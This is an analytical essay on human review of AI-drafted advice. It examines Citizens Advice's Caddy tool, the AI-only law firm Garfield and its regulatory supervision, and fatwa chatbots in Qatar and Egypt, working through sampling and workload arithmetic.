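Even a correct answer can be bad advice. In CPAG's webinar, Baljit Badesha of Nucleus Legal Advice described clients who arrive having already decided on a debt relief order, which can write off the debts of someone with little income and few assets. Depending on the tenancy, the landlord and the council's policy, the order could leave them homeless. Someone still has to ask about the client's home, because if an adviser asks Caddy only whether the client qualifies for an order, the draft may be accurate and the supervisor may approve it.

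i.AI now also reports a "90% approval rating from advisers" for Caddy. This is how advisers rate the tool, so it does not mean that the share of drafts passing review has risen from 80% to 90%. The 80% figure is itself at least a year and a half old, and newer language models may produce drafts that need fewer corrections.

### A day of 100 questions

Suppose an office's advisers ask 100 questions a day and, without Caddy, supervisors take ten minutes to answer each one. Answering them all takes 1,000 minutes, or more than two people's working days.

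Suppose supervisors using Caddy check 100 drafts a day, at two minutes each. They pass 80 and spend another ten minutes writing a new answer for each of the other 20. They would spend 160 minutes on the good drafts and 240 on the bad ones, or 400 in total, and save 600 minutes a day.

The 80% comes from the trial, but the two and twelve minutes are guesses, and the saving depends heavily on the first of them. If a bad draft always costs ten minutes on top of the check, the total is:

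minutes per day = 100 × minutes to check a draft + 10 × number of drafts to repair

| Time to check each draft | 80 drafts pass | 60 drafts pass | 40 drafts pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes | 400 | 600 | 800 |
| 5 minutes | 700 | 900 | 1,100 |
| 8 minutes | 1,000 | 1,200 | 1,400 |

At an 80% approval rate, the saving disappears when checking takes eight minutes. With two-minute checks, it disappears only when the approval rate falls to 20%. So an office can tolerate a lot of bad drafts if it can check them quickly.

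A quick check may be a poor one. Two minutes is tight for checking the arrears threshold in the tenant's case against the guidance. An office that allowed five minutes could spend half the time saved on better checking and still save 300 minutes a day. Reviewers in an office judged only on speed will be tempted to skim, though it would take experiments to measure how often reviewers miss errors.

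The example also assumes that supervisors used to answer all 100 questions. According to Baker, advisers without Caddy consulted colleagues or searched the guidance themselves. Suppose supervisors used to get only 40 of the 100 questions and spent 400 minutes on them. If Caddy sends them a draft for all 100, they still spend 400 minutes. Advisers spend less time searching, and more answers get a second look, but supervisors save no time. This could explain why supervisors remained a bottleneck in the pilot, and why some advisers wanted to approve low-risk answers without waiting.

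### From "always" to "when needed"

In early 2025, supervisors reviewed every draft, and Andreas Varotsis, i.AI's head of AI capability, said his unit had kept this part of the original design as it expanded the tool. But Stanford Law School reported in the same month that the team was exploring "self-approval options for experienced advisers". The team also hoped to build a bank of "100% accurate" answers that advisers could use without a supervisor's review and that might later support a chatbot for the public.

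By September 2026, more than 40 local offices were using Caddy and over 70 more were on a waiting list. By then, i.AI described the tool as one that "routes responses for human checks when needed". A copy of *Building better frontline services* from 2 July 2026 already included this wording, but on the same day the government's older project summary still said that advisers and supervisors "always" review the content. The older summary may be out of date, different offices may follow different rules, or "when needed" may be loose wording for the old arrangement.

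i.AI does not explain on either page who decides when a check is needed. The adviser might decide, or the software might send certain subjects to a supervisor, or a manager might exempt experienced staff. It is therefore unclear whether any adviser may now approve their own answers and, if so, what qualifies them to do so. The only group that anyone has publicly named as candidates is "experienced advisers", and in March 2025 that was still just an idea.

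The published evidence would not justify letting advisers approve Caddy's drafts themselves. In the trial, supervisors checked the drafts and judged that one in five needed revision. The trial did not test whether advisers working alone would have caught the same problems. They might do worse, because advisers often ask Caddy questions they can't answer themselves. An experienced debt adviser looking for the source of a half-remembered rule is better placed to spot a mistake than a trainee facing an unfamiliar benefit, but may still be a novice on immigration. If Citizens Advice does allow self-approval, it would make sense to grant it by subject and have a supervisor check a random sample of answers afterwards. Sampling has its own problems, discussed below in the case of Garfield, a regulated law firm.

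The bank of "100% accurate" answers needs care too. If supervisors passed 50 drafts in a row on some subject, the true share needing correction could still plausibly be as high as 6%. Stored answers also go out of date, as one about ground 8 would have done in May 2026. Someone would have to be responsible for each answer and withdraw it when the law changes.

### Whether the supervisor is a needless step

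At the talk SCVO reported, an audience member asked whether the supervisor was unnecessary and whether the money would be better spent on training staff. Pearson replied that training is essential, but that the supervisor is a crucial safeguard against the model's errors and human review maintains users' trust. He also said the charity planned to automate responses that were consistently correct.

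The objection has some force because supervisors' time is scarce. In AdviceUK's *Trusted Advice When It Matters* (2026), 51% of the member organisations that responded to a survey had turned clients away in the past year for lack of capacity. In the example above, supervisors spend 160 minutes a day checking drafts they pass unchanged, time an office could use to help more people.

Still, Pearson seems to be right for now. Checking all 100 drafts at two minutes each takes 200 minutes and leads to 20 revisions, one for every ten minutes of checking. Some revisions will only improve the wording, but if even one in five prevents a serious mistake, preventing each mistake takes 50 minutes of checking. That is worth the time when the mistake could be telling a tenant not to bother attending her hearing. The argument fails if supervisors approve drafts without really reading them, because the check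 then delays the advice and gives little protection.

Training is also more a complement to review than an alternative. Caddy's records show which subjects each adviser asks about, and Pearson said the charity was using a dashboard of these records to find gaps in advisers' knowledge. Supervisors' corrections could also be useful for training, provided advisers see what was wrong with the draft as well as the corrected answer.

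### Immigration advice

For immigration questions, there is also a legal reason to keep a qualified person in the process. According to LawWorks, a charity that supports free legal work, charities that no other legal regulator covers need accreditation from the Immigration Advice Authority (IAA, formerly the OISC) before they can give immigration advice. The IAA can prosecute people who give such advice illegally. It registers advisers at three levels of competence, so an adviser who can handle a basic application may not be allowed to take on a more complicated case.

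Caddy has no accreditation of its own. Pearson said this was because Caddy does not give advice directly, as a human supervisor working under the organisation's accreditation validates every response. This was the developer's reading of the rules, not the regulator's ruling, but it is sensible. It depends on the supervisor's check, so if an adviser could approve an immigration answer alone, it would hold only if that adviser had the right authorisation for the case. A general rule letting experienced advisers approve their own answers would not be enough, because years of debt work do not authorise an adviser to advise on asylum.

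### Which questions suit a machine

Some questions are poorly suited to a drafting tool, even with good reviewers. An experiment at the Department for Education, which runs education policy in England, looked at which ones. A central team of specialists there writes policy guidance and spends much of its time answering questions from regional officers. *Experimenting with generative AI to support delivery officers at DfE*, by the digital agency dxw, describes the three months it and the department spent testing whether an assistant could help the specialists answer accurately and more quickly.

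The team built two assistants in Copilot Studio, Microsoft's software for making chatbots, and gave them selected guidance documents and intranet pages. Officers first commented on a prototype's answers to old questions. The team then improved the prototype and asked officers to use it on new questions for two weeks and keep a diary.

dxw concluded that an assistant is most likely to help when the documentation contains the answer, is long, and sticks to one subject. The question should take a person some time to answer, and the user should know enough to recognise a wrong answer. The assistants could not handle questions that depended on knowledge of local circumstances, but they could find the relevant national guidance for an expert who had that knowledge.

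These conclusions come from dxw, the contractor, which gives no error rate or measured time saving. But they are plausible, and the workload example supports one of them. If a supervisor can answer a question from memory in two and a half minutes, Caddy saves no time when a check takes two minutes and 80% of drafts are approved, because repairing the other 20% adds an average of half a minute per question. So the easiest questions may be the worst ones to send to Caddy, even though they are the safest.

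The tenant's question about ground 8 fits most of dxw's conditions. The guidance covers it, and finding the right rule takes time. But her best course also depends on her circumstances, so Caddy could find the threshold while the adviser considers her situation. Citizens Advice also covers many overlapping subjects, which dxw found harder for an assistant than a single subject. Caddy identifies the subject before it searches, which may help, but a question about debt and housing belongs to both subjects.

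The department's specialists used the assistant themselves, whereas with Caddy a less experienced adviser handles the question and a more experienced supervisor checks the draft. The specialists could rephrase a question, follow the links and discard a bad answer without anyone else. This resembles self-approval, and it worked best where users already had the expertise that a supervisor provides at Citizens Advice. Even then, the answers needed rewriting for their readers. Regional officers found the authoritative style that suited the specialists harder to use, so the team had a later version write different parts of an answer in different voices.

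### Letters that record advice already given

The Money Advice Trust, a charity that runs the National Debtline phone service, uses AI at a later stage, to draft the letter that confirms the advice to the client after a call. Joseph (2026), the charity's director of strategy and transformation, writes in *Harnessing AI to transform Confirmation of Advice letters* that people across the debt advice sector find such letters too long, complex and generic to help clients act. The charity and a technology partner developed a model that drafts a personal letter in plain English, with the next steps in order of priority. They trained it on call transcripts, client records and examples of excellent letters.

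Advisers tested the model in two pilots that produced over 500 letters. More than 45% were ready to send without changes, and another 47% needed edits that took less than two to three minutes. The rest, at most 8% or about 40 letters out of 500, needed more work or may have been unusable.

Caddy's 80% is hardly comparable with the 45% figure. A letter covers a whole conversation and contains many statements, any of which an adviser might want to change, while a Caddy draft answers one question. An adviser may also be fussier about a letter that the client will keep than about notes for a phone call. The charity might reasonably prefer a tool whose drafts often need small edits to one whose drafts seldom need editing but are sometimes badly wrong.

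The time saving is uncertain here too. The two to three minutes cover editing, but advisers must also read every letter, including those they send unchanged. Joseph does not say how long a letter took before, so we cannot tell how much time the charity saves. The charity's main aim was to send letters that clients would understand and act on, rather than to save time. It still plans to test whether the new letters improve clients' outcomes.

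Joseph insists that staff must always review the letters for inaccuracies and assumptions. An adviser who took the call can do this well because they know what they and the client said, and can see at once if the letter names the wrong creditor or promises something nobody discussed. They are less likely to notice a mistake in their own advice. If they misunderstood a rule during the call, an accurate letter will repeat the mistake and they will probably approve it, so a second person who knows the rule is needed to catch it.

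## A law firm whose solicitors answer for the machine: Garfield

Garfield.Law, an English law firm that recovers small debts, uses software to write letters and court papers. The client decides whether to send them, whereas at Citizens Advice a supervisor approves each of Caddy's drafts before the client hears the answer. Garfield's solicitors are responsible for all the letters and court papers, including any they have not read.

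The Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA), which regulates solicitors in England and Wales, announced in 2025 that it had authorised Garfield, the first purely AI-based firm it had approved. The licence dates from 14 March that year, according to the SRA's *Register of licensed bodies (ABS)*. Philip Young, a commercial litigator, founded the firm with Daniel Long, a quantum physicist. Young had been helping his brother-in-law, a plumber, chase customers who didn't pay. In small claims the loser does not generally pay the winner's legal costs, so hiring a solicitor to recover a few thousand pounds rarely makes sense.

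### From invoice to trial

Suppose a customer owes a plumber £1,200. The plumber uploads the invoice and any contract, and Garfield handles the claim from there. The table is based on Legal Futures' *SRA authorises first AI-only law firm* and *Garfield Law*, the American Arbitration Association's August 2025 interview with the founders.

| Stage | What the software does | What the client does |
|---|---|---|
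| Assessment | Extracts the facts, checks that the claim is in time and under £10,000, and looks up a company's accounts to see if it can pay | Supplies documents and corrects mistakes |
| First letters | Drafts a "polite chaser" (£2) or a formal letter before action (£7.50) | Chooses the letter, checks the facts and approves it |
| The debtor's reply | Assesses the reasons given and drafts a response | Answers questions and approves the response |
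| Claim | Files the claim electronically with the court, and applies for judgment if the debtor does not respond | Approves each filing |
| Defence | Drafts a response, prepares the client for a compulsory telephone mediation, and puts together the trial documents | Attends the mediation and approves the documents |
| Trial | Writes an outline of the argument | Speaks in court, or has a barrister do it |

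Neither account describes a solicitor having to approve a document before it goes out. Wooff (2026), in *A Spotter’s Guide to the AI Law Firm*, likewise says that documents go out once the user is comfortable with them.

The client's approval is a better check on facts than on procedure. The plumber will notice if the letter names the wrong customer or leaves out a payment. But he came to Garfield because he didn't know the procedure, so he probably won't notice if the letter gives the customer too little time to reply.

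The founders try to prevent legal errors by limiting what the language model decides. Young wrote out the steps of a debt claim as fixed rules that control which actions are available at each point. Ordinary code checks conditions such as the £10,000 cap and the time limit for suing, while language models extract facts from documents and draft text within the limits set by the rules. The research on eligibility rules favoured this division. Long said the team spent more time testing the product than building it, partly by having a language model play a client with a debt.

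Some decisions don't reduce to such rules. Legal Futures reports that the software advises users whether they have a claim, while Legal Era's *SRA authorises first law firm providing legal services* reports that Garfield's website rules out advice on the merits of a case. Both can be true, because code can establish that the plumber's claim is in time, but predicting whether a judge will believe his account of a conversation in the customer's kitchen takes judgement. He may have to make that prediction without help.

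Clients could also be unsure whether they have hired a law firm. Garfield is one, but its listing in the app store of Xero, an accounting company, offers to recover invoices "without hiring a solicitor". When a Law Gazette columnist tried to interview the assistant on Garfield's website, it replied that it could not act as a lawyer or give legal advice and that he should instruct a solicitor.

### What the regulator required

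The SRA spent eight months on the application. According to its news release, named solicitors are responsible for all the system's outputs and for anything that goes wrong. The release also says the SRA sought reassurance about how the firm would check the quality of work, keep client information confidential and avoid conflicts of interest. Garfield may take a step only after the client has approved it. The firm also had to supervise claims more closely during the launch.

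The release does not set a maximum error rate. Young told the American Arbitration Association that the SRA had told him performing as well as a reasonably competent human was already more than good enough. He also told Legal Futures that the firm can "track mathematically" the quality of its results. If so, publishing the figures would help outsiders judge whether the firm meets that standard.

The regulator was more specific about case law, which the system may not propose. This removes the risk of the system inventing a precedent, which courts have punished lawyers for elsewhere. The ban is a fairly minor limitation in debt claims, which usually depend on facts. But it doesn't stop the system from misreading an invoice or getting a deadline wrong, and if the customer's defence raises a difficult point of law, somebody other than Garfield has to find the cases.

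Like every law firm the SRA regulates, Garfield must also carry professional indemnity insurance, which pays clients who lose money through a firm's negligence. For a limited company such as Garfield, the SRA's rules have set the minimum cover at £3 million per claim, which is plenty for a single debt of up to £10,000. But a software fault can affect many clients in the same way, and an insurer may try to treat a series of related mistakes as one claim. Even then, £3 million would cover 300 clients who each lost the full £10,000.

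Insurance will help less often than one might expect from these sums. The client has to discover the mistake and show that it was negligent and cost them money, which few people would do over a £300 invoice.

### Whether a solicitor still checks everything

In May 2025 Young told the Law Gazette that he was personally checking all of Garfield's outputs, which the Gazette pointed out would not be viable if the system took off. He told Legal Futures that once he was confident in the documents he would move to "risk-based sampling", which means checking only some of them, with a focus on the riskier ones. In August the hosts of the American Arbitration Association's podcast still introduced him as reviewing all the platform's outputs.

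It is unclear whether he has since made the change. In July 2026, Wooff described Young as reviewing AI-generated content and handling escalations and exceptional cases, which fits either arrangement. Robbie (2026), in *AI law firm wins court case in legal profession first*, reported that no lawyer had overseen the work before Garfield's first trial. If that is right, the firm took a contested case to court without the supervision the SRA had described. More probably, the report was loosely worded and meant that the software did the work.

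The firm probably still has few enough claims to check every document rather than only a sample. Clients had started just over 600 claims by summer 2026. If each claim produced five documents, which is a guess, that makes 3,000 documents in about 13 months, or 11 per working day. At five minutes each, Young could read them all in under an hour a day. At 10,000 claims a year, the firm would produce 200 documents per working day, and reading them would take nearly 17 hours a day.

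The low prices also give the firm a reason to sample letters rather than check every one. A solicitor who spent five minutes on each £7.50 letter would check 12 an hour, bringing in £90 before any other costs. Twelve chasers at £2 each would bring in £24.

The timing of the check also matters. Young said he was tracking live claims and watching the documents the system had generated, but he could have done this after the letters went out. If so, even checking every document would not count as review before sending.

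### What Garfield has recovered

Garfield says it has recovered or resolved more than £500,000 for its users, according to Slaughter and May's *First court case win for AI powered law firm*. That averages about £830 for each claim started. Clients may not have received all of that money, since a claim can be "resolved" without full payment. Canadian Lawyer's *A British AI law firm just won a court case* omits "resolved" and says the firm recovered about £500,000. It adds that almost all the claims settled before a hearing.

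Judging the result would require knowing how much clients were seeking and how many gave up. It would also help to know how many debtors would have paid after any formal letter. Legal IT Insider's *Garfield Law shares “£7k in 5 minutes” debt recovery* describes a transport consultancy that recovered about £7,000 after Garfield sent a £7.50 letter. The letter was clearly good value, but a free template might have worked too.

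The first trial was a harder test. Tamires Camal Taquidir, a freelance HR consultant, said a hospitality business owed her £7,000. The business hired a solicitor and a barrister and counterclaimed. She paid Garfield about £400, and its software prepared the claim, the reply to the counterclaim, four witness statements and the trial documents. On 14 May 2026, after a three-hour hearing at Wandsworth County Court, the judge awarded her the £7,000 and dismissed the counterclaim, according to Computer Weekly's *Artificial intelligence-based law firm wins in court*.

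Garfield had instructed a barrister, Dominic Li, shortly before the trial. Li said the case depended on whether an oral agreement existed and what its terms were. He thought Garfield's preparation helped, but he called the advocacy "a fundamentally human exercise". The win shows that the software's papers were good enough for a barrister to use in a real dispute. It is almost no evidence of how often Garfield's clients win, and the details come from the winning side because nobody has reported the judgment.

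Neither Slaughter and May nor Computer Weekly mentions any complaints, but articles about a court victory would be unlikely to include them. Clients of English law firms complain first to the firm, in private, and only unresolved complaints go to the Legal Ombudsman. The people Garfield pursues are not its clients, so a count of client complaints would not include a debtor who received a mistaken demand.

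### The duty to supervise

Solicitors have always delegated work, and professional rules let them do so if they supervise it effectively. Under the SRA's code of conduct, they remain accountable for the work of those they supervise, and firms must have an effective system for supervising clients' matters.

Only authorised people may conduct litigation. In 2025 the High Court ruled that a solicitor's supervision did not by itself entitle a law firm's employee to do so, according to Mondaq's *Court of Appeal overturns ruling in CILEX and others v Mazur*. The Court of Appeal reversed this ruling on 31 March 2026 in *CILEX and others v. Mazur and others*. An unauthorised person may now carry out litigation tasks on behalf of a solicitor, provided the solicitor keeps responsibility for them and properly directs and controls the work.

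The judgment concerned delegation to people, so it doesn't settle what a solicitor may delegate to software. But the regulator's guidance after the ruling, the SRA's *Effective supervision*, takes a similar approach to both. Work that a firm produces with AI needs "appropriate human review", and an authorised individual must keep ultimate responsibility. For delegation in general, the solicitor can either give instructions on each case or design a process that sends anything unusual to a supervisor. Garfield can argue that its fixed rules are such a process, with Young's directions built into the code.

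How much a supervisor must read depends on the risk. For high-risk work, the supervisor may need some awareness of every file. For standardised, low-risk work, a small sample may be enough, but it must include work that the person being supervised did not refer to the supervisor. At Garfield, Young therefore can't rely only on the cases that the software escalates, because it won't escalate a case that it wrongly treats as routine.

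Nominal supervision is not enough. In a hypothetical example from the guidance, a solicitor with their own caseload reviews the work of 10 paralegals only every few months. The SRA would not regard this as effective, according to Legal Futures' *SRA rewrites supervision guidance after Mazur ruling*. Poor supervision can also affect a firm's insurance, as the Bristol Law Society's *Mazur* warns.

### The American rules

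The American Bar Association (ABA) is a voluntary body that writes model rules of conduct, which states can adopt. Model Rule 5.1 covers supervising other lawyers, and Model Rule 5.3 covers assistance from nonlawyers. Both require reasonable efforts to ensure that the work meets professional standards. A supervising lawyer is responsible for another person's misconduct if the lawyer ordered it, knowingly ratified it, or knew of it in time to limit the harm and failed to act.

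The English rule seems stricter about accountability. A supervising solicitor "remains" accountable for the work, whereas an American lawyer who made reasonable efforts and didn't know about the mistake may not have broken Rule 5.3. The gap is narrower in practice because the SRA focuses enforcement on serious failures and an American client can still sue for negligence.

In Formal Opinion 512 (2024), the ABA applied its rules to generative AI. Managers must set clear policies on its use, and supervisors must make reasonable efforts to ensure that staff follow them and are properly trained. The amount of checking required depends on the tool and the task. In one of the opinion's examples, a lawyer who uses AI to summarise many contracts need not read every contract if they have already tested the tool on a smaller set and found the summaries accurate.

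This is close to Young's plan to build up confidence and then sample. But the opinion also says lawyers may not let AI alone advise clients or negotiate their claims. Drafting a reply to a debtor who offers half the money is arguably part of a negotiation. If Garfield's solicitors did not see such replies, the firm would have trouble meeting the American standard, even with the client's approval.

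American states have other obstacles, including laws against unauthorised practice and, in most states, a ban on non-lawyers owning law firms. Bridget McCormack, the American Arbitration Association's president, said in the 2025 interview that she knew of no American jurisdiction ready to approve a service like Garfield.

### What 300 good letters prove

Suppose Young checks 300 letters at random and finds nothing wrong. If a share *p* of all letters contains an error, the chance of this happening is:

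chance of a clean sample = (1 − p)³⁰⁰

When *p* is 1%, the chance is about 5%. So with 95% confidence, he can rule out error rates above about 1%, but not lower ones. An error rate of 1% would mean 100 wrong letters in 10,000, and the sample can't distinguish that from none.

A handy approximation is to divide three by the number of letters checked:

| Letters checked, all correct | Highest plausible error rate | Wrong letters in 10,000 |
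|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 300 |
| 300 | 1% | 100 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 30 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 |

Finding one error in the 300 raises the limit to about 1.6%, or 160 letters in 10,000. The calculation also assumes that Young notices every error in the letters he reads. If he notices only seven in ten and finds none in the 300, the error rate could still be as high as about 1.4%.

Whether a 1% error rate is acceptable depends on the mistake. A clumsy sentence in a hundred payment reminders would do little harm, but a hundred court claims against the wrong people would be a scandal.

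### Errors in rare kinds of case

Software tends to repeat a mistake whenever the same circumstances arise, so its errors may cluster in a few kinds of case. For example, a creditor in England usually has six years to sue on an unpaid invoice, but a part-payment by the debtor can restart the clock. If one letter in 200 depends on this rule and Garfield gets half of those wrong, then out of 10,000 letters, 50 would depend on the rule and 25 of them would be wrong.

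A random sample of 300 would contain only one or two part-payment letters on average, and would have a 47% chance of containing none of the 25 wrong ones. If it contained none, Young could correctly say that the overall error rate was probably below 1%, even though the software was failing half the clients with this problem.

He would do much better to read 10 of the 50 part-payment letters. The chance that all 10 would be correct is about 1 in 3,000, and reading them would take far less time than reading 300 letters. But this kind of risk-based sampling only works for kinds of case that somebody has thought of, so the firm would still need some random checks to find the others.

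In another of the SRA's fictional cases, a law firm used a template to advise clients on leases from one housing developer. The developer changed its standard terms, nobody updated the template, and the advice was wrong for more than five years. The supervising partner had checked almost none of it. Sampling would have helped only if she had compared the letters with the leases, because the letters would have read well on their own. Similarly, someone checking one of Garfield's letters needs to compare it with the invoice. If the law or the language model changes in May, finding no errors in a March sample is little evidence that June's letters are correct.

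### One name on thousands of files

The case for Garfield rests largely on what its clients would do otherwise. Young said that between £6 billion and more than £23 billion of small debts go uncollected in England each year, depending on the survey. A plumber who can't afford a solicitor may write off the money or ask a general chatbot, and if the chatbot is wrong, nobody is accountable. With Garfield, the plumber has an insurer, a regulator that meets the firm every quarter, and a named solicitor who has good reason to find mistakes early because he could lose his licence.

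This kind of accountability is valuable even when the solicitor hasn't read the letter, because it gives the client someone to complain to. But it doesn't make the letter correct, and most clients will never complain when their losses are small. The firm also has less incentive to prevent errors that neither clients nor debtors are likely to notice.

The main objection is that one solicitor can't know thousands of files. Young is the head of legal practice, the head of finance and the compliance officer, and he has also written some of the code. If the firm grows, he will answer for decisions he has never seen. He would also have to report serious failures in a product he helped build and has an interest in selling.

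Garfield's defenders could reply that he doesn't need to know every file, any more than a partner in a large firm does, and that debt claims are far more uniform than most legal work. The software records every step, which makes patterns easier to find than they would be in the work of a team of paralegals, and one correction to the code fixes all later letters of that kind. The firm also has other lawyers. Legal Futures counted four solicitors and a barrister among a team of about 15, although the Law Gazette described a startup with five employees.

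This reply is convincing for first letters, which are cheap, repetitive and fairly easy to correct, but much less so for contested claims. A defence or counterclaim can expose the client to a loss, and the right response depends on evidence and judgement. A solicitor should therefore read every document in a contested claim. If almost all claims settle before a hearing, as Canadian Lawyer reports, contested claims should be few enough to make this affordable.

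Default judgments deserve the same treatment. When the debtor does not respond, Garfield applies for judgment without a hearing. The debtor may have no defence, or may not know about the case because the claim went to an old address. The client wants to be paid and has little reason to look for a problem. A solicitor could check the address and the debt in a few minutes, and this may be the only check before the court enters a judgment that can damage the debtor's credit record for six years.

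## Fatwa services that refer hard questions to a mufti

Garfield's solicitors are responsible for every letter, including those they never read. In fatwa services in Qatar, Egypt and Saudi Arabia, by contrast, software answers the easier questions from material that scholars have already approved and refers the harder ones to a mufti. This makes good use of scarce scholars if the software can identify the hard questions. But it has to identify them before a mufti sees them, and a short, ordinary question can turn out to be very hard.

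### How a mufti works

Dar al-Ifta, Egypt's official fatwa authority, expects a mufti to have good character as well as learning. According to its *Using AI applications to obtain fatwas*, a mufti must be a Muslim of sound mind, honest, upright, vigilant and able to derive rulings. Even a brilliant scholar who lacks these qualities doesn't qualify. Jurists set strict requirements because they see a mufti as signing a ruling on God's behalf, and they know that muftis make mistakes.

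In January 2026 Egypt's Grand Mufti, Nazir Ayyad, described four stages in issuing a fatwa, according to the Egyptian news site Sada El-Balad. The mufti forms an accurate picture of the case, classifies it under Islamic law, applies the ruling to the circumstances, and weighs the consequences for the person and for society.

Suppose a man in Cairo writes: "I was angry last night and told my wife she was divorced. Does it count?" In Sunni law a husband can divorce his wife by saying so. After a first or second divorce he can take her back during a waiting period of roughly three months. After a third he can't, unless she has since married someone else and that marriage has ended. So he needs to know whether last night's words counted and how many times he has said them before.

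In a hypothetical divorce case, the mufti asks the husband exactly what he said, what he remembers of it, and whether it has happened before. The husband said the same thing in 2023, but he left it out of his message because the couple made up within a week and he considers it settled. The mufti also wants to hear from the wife, who may remember different words or a third occasion. According to *E-Fatwa in the AI Age*, from Egypt's Dar Al-Ifta, divorce investigations require input from both spouses.

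The next step is to classify the husband's words. "You are divorced" is explicit, whereas "go back to your parents" generally counts only if he meant it as a divorce. His degree of anger also matters, and the fourteenth-century jurist Ibn al-Qayyim distinguished three. The divorce counts if he was angry but knew what he was saying, and it doesn't if he was too enraged to know. Jurists disagree about the degree in between, when he knew what he was saying but had largely lost control of himself.

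The mufti then has to decide which of these men the husband is. The husband remembers the whole quarrel, which suggests that he knew what he was saying. But he wants his wife back, and if he has read that blind rage cancels a divorce, he may now remember more rage than he felt. Callers to the student-built housing hotline similarly changed their answers when they sensed they would be rejected. A mufti can ask him to tell the story again from the beginning and listen for changes.

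Finally, the mufti considers the consequences of the answer. If last night's divorce counted, it was the second, and the mufti should tell the husband plainly that one more would end the marriage. The couple may also need help with whatever they keep fighting about. Ayyad points out in *Resolving Family Issues* that in serious disputes the Quran tells the parties to appoint an arbiter from each family.

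A mistake in either direction is serious. If the answer wrongly tells the couple that the divorce took effect, they may separate while they are still married. If it wrongly tells them that it didn't, nothing will seem wrong at first. But after another such quarrel, they will believe the husband has used two divorces when he has used three, and will go on living as a married couple even though they are no longer married under religious law.

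Software could prepare a good deal of this:

| Stage | What software could prepare | What the mufti decides |
|---|---|---|
| Picture the case | Take down the husband's account, ask a fixed list of questions, and invite the wife to give her own account separately | Whom to believe, and what is still missing |
| Classify it | Find earlier fatwas on anger and summarise where the schools of law disagree | Whether these words, said in this state, were a divorce |
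| Apply the ruling | Count the earlier divorces and estimate when the waiting period ends | Which opinion to follow for this couple |
| Weigh the consequences | List nearby counselling and mediation services | What to tell them, and whether anybody is in danger |

Ayyad accepts most of the preparation. He writes that AI can locate texts, summarise scholars' positions, translate, and help people formulate their questions before they approach a scholar. That last kind of help is probably the most valuable here, because the missing fact is the divorce in 2023. A fixed list of questions would be safer than letting a language model choose what to ask, because FETCH's model-written questions usually missed hidden domestic abuse, which a wife's side of a quarrel could also include.

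### Fatwa Chat in Qatar

Qatar's Ministry of Endowments and Islamic Affairs runs Fatwa Chat, which people use through WhatsApp or Telegram. It searches more than 400,000 fatwas by meaning as well as wording, so it can match a question in a local dialect to an answer in formal Arabic. Jassim Al-Ali, who heads the ministry's religious guidance department, presented the service at a forum in Doha in July 2026. IslamOnline, a website that helped organise the forum, reported his talk.

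Al-Ali said that Fatwa Chat can refer people directly to human muftis when an issue is novel and complex and needs *ijtihad*, fresh reasoning from the sources of the law. IslamOnline's account doesn't specify whether the software makes the referral or the user has to ask for it, and it gives no rule for what counts as complex.

Taken literally, this standard would miss the husband in Cairo. His question isn't novel. Men have asked it for centuries, and an archive of 400,000 fatwas probably contains many answers to it. The software would find a close match, and nothing obvious would trigger a referral. His case is hard because of his circumstances, most of which he hasn't mentioned.

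The service draws on Fanar, a generative AI platform owned by the Qatari state. Al-Ali argued that Fanar's public ownership and academic partners protect against hallucinations. A state-owned language model can misreport a passage like any other, though the ownership and partnerships may well help the ministry control which sources the system uses. Misreporting matters less if Fatwa Chat shows people the original fatwa in full. The main danger then is that the fatwa was written for somebody in a different situation.

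### Why 99% satisfaction does not show correctness

Al-Ali also reported a user satisfaction rate of 99%. IslamOnline doesn't report how many people responded, what the ministry asked them, or whether it asked before or after they acted on the answer.

Even a careful survey would be a poor measure of accuracy, because people who ask for a fatwa don't know the answer and often can't tell whether the one they get is right. Suppose that 1,000 people use the service and 80 of them get wrong answers. If one in ten of those 80 notices, eight will be dissatisfied. Add two people who dislike a correct answer, and the satisfaction rate is 99%, although only 92% of the answers were correct.

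Users can even be more satisfied with a wrong answer than a correct one. The husband hopes to hear that his marriage is unaffected, and would probably give a higher rating if he were wrongly told this than if he were correctly told that he had one divorce left. Caddy's approval rate was an imperfect measure of accuracy, but it came from supervisors who knew the subject.

The ministry could measure accuracy with the same blind comparison that would work for Caddy, with muftis in place of supervisors. It should also ask the muftis which of the questions the software answered they would have wanted to handle themselves, because, as at Garfield, the referred cases alone can't show this. If muftis read 300 of those questions and thought that 15 needed a scholar, the software would be failing to refer about 5% of the questions it kept. If the service answered 10,000 questions a month by itself,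 about 500 people a month would miss a conversation with a mufti that they should have had.

### Hasin in Egypt

Egypt's plan has a clearer rule. Dar al-Ifta's platform Hasin (حصين, roughly "fortified") will explain the general principles on a subject but refer complicated personal cases to a specialist mufti. These include cases about inheritance and personal status (marriage and divorce), Ayyad told reporters, according to Sada El-Balad.

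Hasin also lets users either question a language model, and ask it to explain further, or send their own question to Dar al-Ifta for a documented reply, according to Sada El-Balad's *باستخدام الذكاء الاصطناعي.. أمين الفتوى*. Someone who knows their case is unusual can therefore go to a scholar without needing a referral from the model. The model is closed, and Dar al-Ifta supplies its material.

So far this is all a plan. In October 2026 Dar al-Ifta was preparing to launch Hasin within two days, according to Sada El-Balad's *منصة حصين.. دار الإفتاء تطلق مشروعا عالميا يضم 10 ملايين فتوى*. On 26 November an admiring opinion piece, Vetogate's *حصين.. هدية فضيلة المفتي للعالم الإسلامي* (2026), still described the launch as upcoming. The piece rightly says that accuracy and trust will be better measures of success than downloads, but nobody can measure either yet.

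Most of the detail about Hasin comes from Sada El-Balad, an outlet friendly to the project. A charitable foundation chaired by the politician Mohamed Abou El Enein helped to pay for Hasin and promised it publicity, including an "Ask Hasin" programme on Sada El-Balad's television channel, according to the outlet's *النائب محمد أبو العينين يعلن انطلاق "اسأل حصين" على "صدى البلد"*. Its reports are a reasonable guide to what officials have promised, but not to how well the platform works.

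One advantage of referring questions by subject is that software can recognise that a message is about divorce much more easily than it can judge whether a particular divorce is complicated. The rule would send the husband's question to a mufti, however ordinary it looked. Dar al-Ifta could also easily check the rule by searching the answered questions for words such as "divorce" and reading the results.

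The disadvantage is the muftis' workload. Vetogate's *المؤشر العالمي للفتوى يرصد أبرز قضايا الأحوال الشخصية* (2026), citing a research unit attached to Dar al-Ifta, reports that family problems made up 40% of the public's questions in the first half of 2026 and that divorce took up half of the interest. If Hasin received the same mix and referred every family question, muftis would have to answer 400 out of every 1,000 questions, plus those on inheritance. If the sorting missed one family question in 20, the software would answer 20 of the 400 itself.

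Men made up 71% of the questioners, so a chatbot that answered these questions directly would often have only the husband's account.

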